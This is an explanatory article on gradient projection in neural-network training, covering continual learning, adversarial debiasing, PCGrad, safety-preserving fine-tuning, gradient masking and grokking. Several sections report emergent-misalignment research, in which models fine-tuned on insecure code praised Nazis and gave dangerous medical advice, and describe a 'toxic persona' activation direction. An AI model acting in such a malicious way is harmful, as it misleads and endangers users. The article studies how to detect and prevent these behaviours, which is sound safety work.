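# Separating learned features by projecting gradients during training

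## Gradients, learned directions and what a projection removes

Gradient projection trains a neural network while keeping its weights from moving along one chosen direction. It removes the part of each update that lies along that direction and applies the rest. One established use is continual learning, in which a network must learn several tasks in sequence without overwriting the earlier ones. A newer use is to separate two things a network learns from the same data, such as a skill its developers want and a habit that happens to accompany the skill in the examples.

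In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) trained a small chat model on financial advice from Reddit, sampled so that 70% of the posts leaned politically right. The model's answers about healthcare, immigration and gun control then shifted to the right as well. The political slant is a spurious factor because it accompanies the task in the data but isn't needed to give good financial advice.

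### The gradient step

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, of which a large language model has billions. During training a single number, the loss, measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. The gradient g is the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to every weight: each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight grows. Gradient descent therefore steps the other way,

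w ← w − ηg

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. For any small step −ηs, the loss falls by about η(g·s), where the dot product g·s multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. With s = g, the ordinary step, the fall is η(g·g). These figures are correct "to first order", meaning that they ignore the curvature of the loss. They also assume plain gradient descent; common optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient, so a projected gradient need not produce a projected step.

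The loss scores an answer as a whole. If every example of good advice also has a partisan tone, reproducing the tone lowers the loss just as reproducing the advice does, and the gradient contains slopes for both. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues write each example's gradient as the sum of one part for the task and one for the spurious factor. This is a modelling assumption, as they acknowledge, because training computes only the total, and splitting it into parts requires additional information.

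### Features and the two kinds of direction

A feature is a property of the input or the behaviour that the network represents or acts on, such as the shape of a digit or a tone of voice. Much research on the internals of networks treats features as directions, and a direction can lie in one of two spaces.

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, the activations, which can be treated as a point in activation space. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for meaningful directions in the middle layer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, using an auxiliary network that breaks activations into a small number of active components. One component, which they named the "toxic persona", corresponds to a direction in this space. Adding a multiple of that direction to the activations made the ordinary model start giving malicious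 answers. Subtracting it made such answers rarer in models that had become malicious through further training.

Weight space has one axis for every weight, so each point in it is an entire network. The change in the weights from the start to the end of training is a direction in this space, and it applies to every input the network receives afterward. A "learned direction" can belong to either space, and not specifying which one causes much confusion.

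Changes to a model's weights and changes to its activations are related but not interchangeable. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compared small changes to the activations entering one block of a language model with small changes to the block's weight matrices. To first order, their effects on the output have the same form, apart from one term that comes from changing the last matrix. But the two kinds of change can produce different sets of functions. A typical block adds a computed term F(x) to its own input x. Retraining the matrix that produces F(x) can rescale that term but leaves x unchanged, whereas a linear change to the activations after the addition acts on the sum x + F(x).

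### What a projection means inside one layer

A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W to give y = Wx. Let δ be the output error, the slope of the loss with respect to y. The gradient with respect to the weights is then the outer product of error and input,

G = δxᵀ

a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is δᵢ times xⱼ. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, derive this for a squared-error loss, where δ is simply Wx minus the target, and note that it holds for any fully connected layer once δ stands for the error arriving from the layer above.

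The formula gives a weight gradient an output side and an input side, and one can block a direction on either side. For example, if δ = (2, 1) and x = (1, 3), then G has rows (2, 6) and (1, 3). Let u be a unit vector in the output space and v a unit vector in the input space, both equal to (1, 0).

| What is blocked | Formula | Rows of the remaining gradient | What the step cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
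| Output direction u | G − uuᵀG | (0, 0) and (1, 3) | The output along u, for any input |
| Input direction v | G − Gvvᵀ | (0, 6) and (0, 3) | The whole response to an input along v |
| The pair uvᵀ | G − (uᵀGv)uvᵀ | (0, 6) and (1, 3) | Only the strength with which v drives u |

Blocking an output direction stops the layer from learning to write anything new in that direction, whatever the input. Blocking an input direction still lets the layer learn to write in any direction, but not in response to that part of the input. Saha and colleagues block input directions because continual learning aims to keep old inputs producing their old outputs. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues block only the pairing of an input direction with an output direction, which restricts learning far less. In a square layer 5,120 units wide, blocking one output direction removes 5,120 of about 26 million independent directions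 of weight change, while blocking one pair removes one.

The outer product also links activation space to weight space. After a step on the example above, the layer's output for another input z shifts by −η(x·z)δ. The shift always lies along δ, and its size depends on how closely z resembles x. A single direction u in activation space therefore corresponds to a family of directions uvᵀ in weight space, one for each input direction v that can produce an output along u.

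### The projection formula and its price

To project a direction d out of a gradient g, subtract the component of g that lies along d:

g' = g − (g·d / d·d) d

The projected gradient g' is the closest vector to g that is at right angles to d. Since g·g' equals the squared length of g', a small descent step using g' never raises the loss that g came from. The length and sign of d don't affect g'. The projection blocks movement in both directions along d, so the network can't learn or unlearn the feature along d, and the weights keep whatever component along d they had before training.

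For several directions at once, collect them in a matrix Q whose columns have unit length and stand at right angles to one another. Then

g' = g − QQᵀg

removes everything in the subspace they span. The condition on Q is easy to overlook. Suppose g = (3, 1) and the two directions are (1, 0) and (1, 1). Together they span the whole plane, so nothing should survive. Subtracting the component along each separately takes away (3, 0) and then (2, 2), which leaves (−2, −1), a vector that points almost directly against the original gradient.

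Now take a single direction, d = (2, 1), and the same g = (3, 1). The dot product g·d is 7 and d·d is 5, so the formula subtracts 1.4 times d, or (2.8, 1.4), and leaves

g' = (0.2, −0.4)

The projection reduces the squared length from 10 to 0.2, which is 2% of its original value. First-order progress on the task, per unit of learning rate, falls by the same amount. The second entry also changes sign, so the projected step moves the second weight in the opposite direction from the ordinary step. A learning rate fifty times larger would restore the first-order progress, but the step would be about seven times as long as the original, and the first-order estimate may not hold over that distance.

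The projection removes so much of the gradient here because g and d are nearly parallel. The share of the gradient's squared length that remains is 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between g and d. A cosine of 0.5 leaves 75%, 0.9 leaves 19%, and the 0.99 in this case leaves 2%. Separating strongly overlapping features therefore removes most of the gradient, and no refinement of the formula changes that. Work on continual learning found the same limit. *TRGP* (2022), which relaxes the constraint for related tasks, describes the extreme case in which the inputs of a new task lie entirely within the subspace of old inputs, so the projected gradient is zero and the layer learns nothing. *Restricted Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual Learning* (2023) likewise attributes weaker performance on new tasks to the strict form of the constraint.

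### Removing A from B is not removing B from A

Suppose d in the example is the gradient of a second objective. Projecting d out of g left (0.2, −0.4). Projecting g out of d subtracts 0.7 times (3, 1) from (2, 1) and leaves (−0.1, 0.3). Each gradient keeps 2% of its squared length, but the remainders point in nearly opposite directions.

An example with three weights shows why, with A = (3, 1, 0) and B = (3, 0, 1). The first weight affects both objectives, the second affects only A's, and the third affects only B's.

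- Removing A from B leaves (0.3, −0.9, 1).
- Removing B from A leaves (0.3, 1, −0.9).

Either way, the projection removes nine tenths of the shared component from the gradient that remains in use. The formula treats what A and B have in common as part of whichever one is removed. If A stands for a hostile persona in code and B for programming skill, and both need the network to write working Python, then removing A also removes most of the Python component, as if it belonged to the persona.

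The projection also makes B's gradient push the second weight by −0.9, although that entry was originally zero. The small movement still allowed on the shared weight would help A, so the projection cancels that benefit by moving the second weight, which only A needs, in the direction that hurts A. The remaining gradient therefore helps B while holding A's loss constant, which is different from isolating the part of B that has nothing to do with A.

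Removing from A everything it shares with B does not avoid the problem, because what remains of A is at right angles to B, and projecting it out of B removes nothing. Any useful compromise needs evidence, beyond the two vectors themselves, about which part of their overlap belongs to the habit.

### Singular values and low-rank updates

Two standard tools turn up wherever people apply these formulas to language models. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces,

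M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

in which each uᵢ is an output direction, each vᵢ an input direction, and each singular value σᵢ a strength, sorted from largest to smallest. The u's are mutually at right angles, and so are the v's. The gradient of a single example, δxᵀ, is already one such piece. A weight change built up over thousands of examples is a sum of many, and SVD sorts it into a few strong components and a tail of weak ones. Keeping the first k gives a subspace of rank k, in the form that the projection needs.

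LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to fine-tune a large model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and train only an addition to it,

W = W₀ + BA

where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. Their shared inner dimension r caps the rank of the addition. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. On GPT-3 a rank of one or two was enough in some of their tests, although the full matrices had a rank of up to 12,288. For gradient projection LoRA has an obvious attraction: the product BA is a complete record of what fine-tuning changed in that matrix, and SVD can take it apart.

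### Emergent misalignment

Much of the recent work uses emergent misalignment as its test case. This is broadly harmful or hostile behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues, who reported it in 2025, fine-tuned models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The resulting models praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The rate of misaligned answers varied with the questions, from 20% on eight selected questions to 6% on a wider set of 48, according to Nadaf (2026) in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

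The most informative control kept the insecure answers but changed the requests, so that the user explicitly asks for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Models trained on this educational dataset did not become broadly misaligned, yet *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that such models write insecure code about as often as models trained on the original data. The narrow skill can therefore exist without the broad misalignment, at least on ordinary questions, which gives some reason to think a change to the training procedure might also separate them.

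The control is less clean than it first appeared. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) put the standard test questions inside a prompt that resembled the educational training data by mentioning the preparation of class materials. With this prompt, GPT-4.1 models trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, though they had looked harmless without it. GPT-4o models did so only 0.3% of the time. Nadaf found no protective effect in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version.

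Nadaf also measured how far the first update from each dataset shifts the model towards misaligned answers on unrelated prompts. The effect was only about 7% larger for insecure code, and the two datasets' effects correlated at 0.99 across 75 groups of prompts. This correlation compares effects on a fixed set of test answers rather than measuring the angle between two gradients, so it can't be used directly as c in the 1 − c² formula. But it suggests that only a small part of the gradient reflects the difference between a malicious and an innocent reading of the same code.

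### Three questions for any projection

The formulas take d as given, but researchers must first find it, using labelled examples of the unwanted behaviour or the weights of a model that has already learned it. If d also contains part of the wanted task, projecting it out will remove that too. It matters just as much whether the projection is applied to activations or to weight gradients. When Nadaf removed one subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, broad misalignment did not form. Removing the same subspace from the weight gradient made almost no difference, though the two runs trained different sets of matrices.

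What is left after the projection depends partly on arithmetic (the 2% or the 75%) and partly on the network, which may be able to produce the same behaviour in other ways. Blocking uvᵀ in one layer does not stop training from building the feature out of different directions or in a different layer.

A low rate of bad answers on a standard test is weak evidence that a projection has removed a habit. The educational GPT-4.1 models rarely gave bad answers on such a test, but gave more of them when the prompt resembled their training data. A fall in the rate is also hard to interpret unless projecting out a random direction fails to produce it, because a projection that only slows learning will reduce the habit along with everything else.

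## Projecting the gradient of one objective out of another's

The most direct way to choose d is to take it from a second loss. Suppose researchers can compute one loss, L_A, for the task they are training and another, L_B, for something that this training should leave alone. The gradient of L_B then supplies the direction, and nobody has to locate a feature inside the network. Write a and b for the two gradients, taken with respect to the same weights. With b in the place of d, the projection formula becomes

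a' = a − (a·b / b·b) b

The projection guards against both increases and decreases in L_B. An increase is a concern when L_B measures an ability worth keeping, and a decrease is a concern when it measures an unwanted behaviour, because a lower loss then means that the model reproduces the behaviour better.

### The first-order guarantee and its error

For any small change s in the weights, Taylor's theorem gives

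L_B(w + s) = L_B(w) + b·s + ½ sᵀHs + …

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L_B, which describes its curvature. The projected step is s = −ηa'. Since a' is at right angles to b, the term b·s is zero, which leaves

L_B(w − ηa') − L_B(w) = ½η² a'ᵀHa' + …

To first order, then, the protected loss doesn't change. The leading error comes from curvature and grows with the square of the learning rate.

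Suppose a model has two weights and L_B = ½(w₁² + 10w₂²). At w = (1, 0), L_B is 0.5 and its gradient b is (1, 0). Suppose also that the other objective's gradient a is (−2, 1) everywhere. An ordinary gradient step of size η raises L_B by 2η + 7η². Projecting b out of a leaves a' = (0, 1), and a step of the same size using a' still raises L_B by 5η².

| Learning rate η | Rise in L_B, ordinary step | Rise in L_B, projected step |
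|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0207 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 9 | 5 |

At a learning rate of 0.01 the projection prevents 98% of the damage. At 1 it prevents 44%.

Small steps help only if b is recomputed as the weights change. Taking 100 steps of 0.01 and recomputing b after each one raises L_B by less than 0.002 in total. With b frozen at its starting value, the same 100 steps move the second weight to −1 and raise L_B by 5, exactly as one step of size 1 does. But with recomputing, L_A falls by only about 0.03 instead of 1, because a and b soon point in almost opposite directions and the projection removes nearly all of a.

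The guarantee also doesn't help at a minimum of L_B, because b is zero there and the formula removes nothing. The whole change in L_B then comes from curvature. In the example, a step from (0, 0) raises L_B by 7η² with or without the method. A network that already does B very well may be close to such a minimum, and its measured b may then be mostly noise from the choice of batch.

### Adversarial debiasing

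Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, applied the formula to a behaviour they wanted to suppress. They trained a predictor together with an adversary, a second model that receives the predictor's output and learns to infer a protected attribute such as sex. If g is the gradient of the predictor's loss and h the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the predictor's weights, the predictor descends along

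g − (g·h / h·h) h − αh

where α is a positive number. The middle term stops the predictor from moving in a direction that makes the adversary's job easier, and the last term makes that job harder.

The update needs both the projection and the last term. If g = (3, 1), h = (1, 0) and α = 1, the update vector without the projection is (2, 1), and a step against it still lowers the adversary's loss at a rate of 2 per unit of learning rate. With the projection, the vector is (−1, 1), and the adversary's loss rises at a rate of 1. Dropping the last term instead would leave the adversary's loss unchanged to first order, so information that already reaches the adversary would stay in the output. Zhang and colleagues say that noise in the gradients would then probably help the adversary. The adversary also keeps training, so each step protects only against its current version.

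The main test used census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The goal was equality of odds, meaning equal error rates for women and men within each true income group. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The false-positive rate rose from 2.5% to 6.5% for women and fell from 9.2% to 7.0% for men. The false-negative rate stayed near 45% for women but rose from 36.7% to 43.5% for men. The remaining differences in error rates between the sexes were not statistically significant, but the method narrowed the gaps partly by making more mistakes about each group.

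This comparison switched the whole procedure on or off, so it can't show how much the projection contributed beyond the −αh term. The predictor was also only a logistic regression, and the wrong settings made training diverge quickly. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning* (2022), a later attempt to use the technique on language, still described how much it can reduce bias as an open question.

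### PCGrad and projection only under conflict

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, wanted one network to learn several useful tasks at once. Their method, PCGrad, projects only when two gradients conflict, which they define as having a negative cosine. If a·b is positive, a small step for either task also helps the other, and removing the shared part would waste that help. If a·b is negative, PCGrad projects each gradient off the other and adds the results:

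a' + b' = (1 − a·b / a·a) a + (1 − a·b / b·b) b

With more than two tasks, the method goes through the other tasks in random order and repeats the check for each. The condition for projecting depends on what L_B measures. If L_B measures an ability worth keeping, a negative a·b is harmful because the step would raise L_B. If it measures an unwanted behaviour, a positive a·b is harmful because the step would teach that behaviour.

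Yu and colleagues argued that conflict between gradients is harmful when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the curvature is high. The first-order prediction then overestimates the gain on the dominant task and underestimates the harm to the other. Conflict alone is not a problem, because adding the gradients is the correct way to reduce the total loss. Their theorem on when one PCGrad step beats an ordinary one therefore requires a sufficiently large learning rate. They estimated the curvature by subtracting the first-order prediction from the actual change in the total loss and doubling the result. On two robot-control tasks, this estimate stayed positive and grew during training. The same calculation works for a protected loss, where the first-order prediction for a projected step is zero, so the curvature term is twice the observed change.

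On a benchmark of 50 simulated robot tasks, PCGrad solved about 70%, while a single network trained normally solved fewer than half. On an image benchmark split into 20 tasks, PCGrad raised the accuracy of a strong existing architecture from 74.7% to 77.5%.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) describes PCGrad as ordinary training on a weighted sum of the losses, with weights that change at every step. This follows because the update above is a sum of the original gradients with larger coefficients. Similarly, a one-sided projection gives a' = a − λb with λ = a·b / b·b, which is the gradient of L_A − λL_B for that fixed λ. The projection chooses the λ that leaves L_B unchanged to first order. It therefore uses no information that a penalty on L_B would lack, but it saves researchers from tuning the penalty by hand.

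Both analyses show that if the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, both projections are zero and PCGrad stops, even where the total loss could still fall. Yu and colleagues expect the noise in batch gradients to prevent this in practice.

### Storing a subspace for old tasks

In continual learning, the data for an old task may no longer be available, so b can't be recomputed. Orthogonal gradient descent, an earlier method that Yu and colleagues discuss as related work, stores gradients from previous tasks and projects each new gradient off the subspace they span. The stored gradients were computed at earlier weights, so the method can have the frozen-direction problem in the example above.

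Gradient projection memory (Saha et al., 2021) stores input directions for each layer instead. If a weight change ΔW satisfies ΔWx = 0 for a stored input x, then (W + ΔW)x equals Wx exactly, at any step size and with no curvature term. If every layer is protected this way, each layer passes the same activations to the next. The guarantee covers only inputs inside the stored subspaces. Because the constraint is strict, the later methods TRGP and Restricted Orthogonal Gradient Projection relax it.

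Both methods came from work on tasks that arrive one after another and usually share a type of loss. Recent work applies the idea to language models that already have a wide range of abilities, and to training stages with quite different losses.

### Protecting general ability during safety training

Training a chat model to refuse harmful requests often makes it worse at other things, a cost known as the alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, try to reduce it by projecting the safety gradient off gradients that represent general ability. Their method, OGPSA, works as follows:

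1. Every few steps, compute one gradient on a small set of examples for each ability to protect.
2. Turn these gradients into directions of unit length at right angles to one another, discarding any that are nearly redundant.
3. Remove the span of these directions from every safety gradient until the next refresh.

Sun and colleagues prove that the projected step reduces the safety loss fastest among all unit steps that leave the reference losses unchanged to first order. The proof assumes that the reference gradients are current, but the method uses slightly old ones.

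In most of their experiments, the protected subspace had only two dimensions, one from examples of helpfulness and one from examples of truthfulness. They trained two open models on 10,000 safety examples, first to imitate good answers and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. All scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B: before, ordinary, OGPSA | Llama3.1-8B: before, ordinary, OGPSA |
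|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (safety) | 44.8, 95.5, 97.1 | 56.6, 99.9, 94.5 |
| WildChat (safety) | 16.0, 65.8, 63.6 | 15.8, 59.4, 45.8 |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 3.3, 0.5, 3.0 | 1.9, 0.3, 3.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.3, 51.9, 64.0 | 67.3, 43.3, 57.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 73.5, 72.1, 70.6 | 71.1, 69.0, 70.0 |

The gains in instruction following are large, and safety falls only slightly on Qwen. It falls clearly on Llama. When Sun and colleagues trained Llama by DPO alone, the projection lowered its StrongReject score from 97.7 to 85.9.

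The "average gain" makes OGPSA look better than the separate benchmark scores do. OGPSA raises this average from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama. These figures match the mean of the relative changes on ten benchmarks, so a benchmark with a very low starting score has a very large influence. On Llama, the move from 0.3% to 3.3% on SimpleQA adds about 16 points to the average, while the other nine benchmarks together subtract between two and three points.

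The ablations, which repeat the training with one ingredient changed, are more informative about the mechanism. With DPO on Qwen, ordinary training left SimpleQA at 1.6%. Refreshing the subspace every five steps kept it at 3.4%, and never refreshing it gave 1.5%, so factual answers lost their protection when the subspace was not updated. MMLU, however, was highest with the frozen subspace. The choice of reference data also mattered. Protecting only helpfulness gave 1.9% on SimpleQA, and protecting only truthfulness gave 3.2%.

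One of the results doesn't follow from the theory. To first order, a projected step can't reduce the safety loss faster than an ordinary step at the same learning rate, yet projection raised Qwen's StrongReject score after DPO from 63.6 to 72.6. The projection may help by regularising training, or the safety loss may be a poor predictor of the benchmark score. In either case, some of the benefit comes from something other than preserving the reference losses.

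OGPSA also did better than gradient projection memory when both were tested on Qwen using only the imitation stage. After training, the model scored 3.6% on SimpleQA with OGPSA and 1.1% with gradient projection memory, though the two methods were close on instruction following. Training with OGPSA took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary training and just over 4 hours for mixing in 10,000 general examples instead of using projection.

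### Protecting safety during fine-tuning

The roles can also be reversed, so that safety is the protected loss and the user's task supplies the training gradient. This may be easier. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace, that the gradients of useful tasks spread over many dimensions, and that a single example can locate the safety direction. A few directions would then cover much more of safety than of general ability.

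*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that fine-tunes its model on data from customers, some of whom include harmful examples. At each step, SafeGrad computes the customer's gradient a and a safety gradient b. If the two conflict, it projects b out of a, and it then adds a multiple of b to the result. The safety loss is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's next-word probabilities have moved from the original model's, computed on 100 trusted safety examples.

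When a quarter of the customer's data was harmful, Gemma-3-4B gave unsafe answers to 53.8% of harmful test prompts after ordinary fine-tuning. SafeGrad reduced this to 4.2%, with accuracy on the customer's task almost unchanged at 93.9%. Simply mixing safety examples into the data reduced the unsafe rate only to 37.5%.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the projection. Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of −0.05 between the two gradients at that level of contamination, and −0.16 when all the data was harmful. By the c² rule, the projection removes 0.25% of the customer gradient's squared length at a cosine of −0.05 and 2.6% at −0.16. It may still be useful. At a cosine of −0.05, with the two gradients weighted equally, the customer's update outweighs the safety term if the customer gradient is more than 20 times as long as the safety gradient. That could happen early in training,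 because the KL loss starts at its minimum, where its gradient is zero.

But the new loss clearly matters. With 20% harmful data, models trained with SafeGrad gave unsafe answers 11.7% of the time when the safety loss was ordinary imitation of refusals, and 4.4% of the time when it was the KL loss. The main comparisons don't include a run with the KL loss and no projection, so they don't show how much the projection adds to that loss.

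Huang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, use a second loss that needs no data at all: half the squared distance between the current weights w and the pretrained weights w₀. Its gradient is b = w − w₀. When the task gradient conflicts with it, their method, DiGraP, applies

a − ω(a·b / b·b) b

with a strength ω between 0 and 1 that each layer learns during training. It starts at zero, because full projection at the beginning would keep the model from fitting the task. It falls again whenever the component from the previous step still agrees with the current task gradient. After fine-tuning on photographs, accuracy on sketches, paintings, infographics and clip art averaged 38.0%, compared with 34.5% for ordinary fine-tuning and 37.6% for the best earlier method in the comparison.

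### Gradient routing as a projection onto chosen weights

The blocked subspace can also be spanned by the axes of individual weights. If the columns of Q are those axes, then g − QQᵀg is the gradient with the entries for those weights set to zero. Researchers fix these directions in advance instead of learning or measuring them, and they can choose a different set for every training example.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) uses masks of this kind to control which examples train which part of a network. In one experiment, a small network compressed images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and then reconstructed them. Images of 0 to 4 could train only the top half of the code and images of 5 to 9 only the bottom half, and training penalized large values in the code. A separate decoder that received just the bottom half could reconstruct 5 to 9,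 but it produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This split doesn't arise by default, because a code learned from one group of digits normally works well for the other group too.

These masks act on the gradients of activations in a few layers, which also alters the gradients of every weight further back. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) mask the weight gradients themselves, so their method, selective gradient masking, is strictly a special case of projection. Examples of an unwanted subject update only a small set of dedicated weights. The researchers switch these weights off on some of the other examples, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. After training, they set the dedicated weights to zero.

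They tested this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. In each layer they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology. After they deleted these weights, the model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to reach the biology performance of an ordinary model. A model that had never seen the articles on biology and neighbouring subjects also needed 350, while one that had lost its biology through a standard unlearning method needed 50. The method slowed general learning by the equivalent of 5 or 6% of the training compute.

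The masks also work when some labels are missing. In a bilingual test, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, so this text could train the whole network. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from fewer than one million tokens. Cloud and colleagues had proposed an explanation they call absorption. Labelled examples first build the relevant features in the dedicated region. That region then helps predict the unlabelled examples, which lowers their loss and leaves less gradient to build the same features elsewhere.

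This comes closer to separating features than the methods with two losses do, because the unwanted knowledge ends up in a part of the network that researchers can delete. But it depends on labels that divide the data, and the mask applies to an entire example (or, in some of the work by Cloud and colleagues, to a single token). When a piece of financial advice has a political slant, the advice and the slant are in the same words, so no assignment of examples to weights will separate them.

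### Non-interference between two losses

Projecting against b keeps one number, L_B, from changing much. If the two features were separated, the network could perform the task without the habit, even on inputs outside both datasets. GRASP, a fine-tuning method that projects out a direction assumed to carry the unwanted trait, aims for this stronger result.

The projection can keep an average loss the same while the losses on individual examples change. Suppose L_B is the mean loss on two examples whose gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so its gradient b is (½, ½). The vector (1, −1) is at right angles to b, so the projection leaves it unchanged. A step against this vector improves the first example and damages the second by the same amount, and L_B doesn't change. Using more reference directions reduces this problem, but each covers only the examples used to compute it.

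The other gap would remain even if L_B stayed exactly constant, because a model can still use an attribute when its output is independent of it. Zhang and colleagues built a small artificial dataset with a protected attribute r and a second input u that is correlated with it. Ordinary training produced a model that scored each case by roughly 0.7u + 0.7r. After adversarial debiasing, the score was about 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. This output is independent of r, as the method intends, so the adversary can learn nothing from it. But the model still uses r almost as heavily as before, now with a negative weight that cancels u's correlation with r. If the relationship between u and r changed, the output would depend on r again.

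## Removing the weight-aligned or high-curvature part of the gradient

Researchers can project gradients without a second loss or labelled features by taking the direction from the network's current state, such as its weights or the curvature of its training loss. Experiments with such directions show what different parts of a single gradient do. In several of them, training went as well as before, or better, with most of the gradient removed.

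### Grokking and the output-scaling direction

Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training data and performing well on new data. In the standard example, a small network learns to add two whole numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. It trains on 40% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answers all of these correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stays near chance until much later, when it jumps to nearly 100%. The jump usually requires weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step.

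Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trace the delay to the loss function. The network gives each possible answer a score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, and the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. If there are two possible answers, with a logit of 2 for the correct one and 0 for the other, the loss is 0.127. Doubling both logits reduces it to 0.018 without changing the network's answer. If the logits were swapped, so that the network was wrong, doubling them would raise the loss from 2.127 to 4.018. So once a network answers every training example correctly, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its logits, without learning anything more about addition.

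In many networks, this scaling corresponds to a known direction in weight space. If a network has n layers, no bias terms and ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero), multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its outputs by cⁿ. Moving along the weight vector w therefore scales the outputs. The slope of the loss in that direction is

w·g = n × average of (Σₖ pₖzₖ − z_y)

where zₖ and pₖ are the logit and probability of answer k, z_y is the correct answer's logit, and the average runs over the training examples. The bracket is negative whenever the correct logit is the largest, so in a network that fits its data, every gradient step pushes the weights outward.

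This component can become a very large part of the gradient. Prieto and colleagues measured cosines of up to 0.9 between the updates and the output-scaling direction in the last layers of their networks. By the c² rule, a cosine of 0.9 means that 81% of the update's squared length lies along that direction. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) reports a similar trend in networks trained with weight decay, where the cosine between gradient and weights went from −0.19 at step 20,000 to −0.89 at step 100,000. By then the gradient was tiny.

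Scaling can also stop training. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves 1 unchanged, so once the correct logit leads the others by about 16, the computed loss and the gradient for the correct answer are both exactly zero. Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly, and their networks then grokked without weight decay. The weights grew substantially during these runs, which is evidence against the idea that grokking requires them to shrink.

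### OrthoGrad

To prevent the scaling itself, Prieto and colleagues use OrthoGrad, which subtracts the part of the gradient along the weights. It applies the usual projection formula with d = w and recomputes the projection at every step. Under plain gradient descent, each step is at right angles to the weights, so the squared length of the weights grows by only η²(g'·g') per step, where g' is the projected gradient.

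Without weight decay, a one-layer transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps using OrthoGrad, while the ordinary optimisers made no progress on the test pairs. For addition, stronger weight decay shortened the delay before generalisation up to a point, but a multiplier of 8 kept the network from generalising fully. OrthoGrad was faster than the best weight-decay setting and had nothing to tune. Its training and test accuracy reached 100% at almost the same time, whereas the networks with weight decay fitted the training pairs first.

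Weight decay opposes growth in the same direction, which would explain why it works and why its effect comes late. At first, scaling up the outputs lowers the classification loss by more than it adds to the penalty on large weights, so the weights keep growing. The other parts of the gradient determine how the weights change only once these two effects balance.

OrthoGrad helps mostly with grokking. On ordinary benchmarks, where the baselines already used some weight decay, it raised accuracy on the CIFAR-100 image set from 60.0% to 62.7%. It made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and slightly lowered scores on ImageNet and a language-modelling test.

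The formula also leaves the network other ways to scale its outputs. For example, suppose a two-layer network has one weight per layer, w = (1, 2), and outputs the product of the weights times the input. If a larger output lowers the loss, the ordinary step is proportional to (2, 1) and raises the product at a rate of 5. Projecting out w leaves (1.2, −0.6), which still raises the product at a rate of 1.8. Projecting out the combined weight vector removes all of the scaling here only if the two weights are equal in size. Applying the projection to each layer separately would prevent this scaling.

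OrthoGrad's success doesn't prove that output scaling is the only cause of the delay. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, attribute grokking to learning at unequal speeds along the gradient's singular directions. They equalise these speeds instead of removing a direction, which also makes grokking much faster and sometimes eliminates the plateau.

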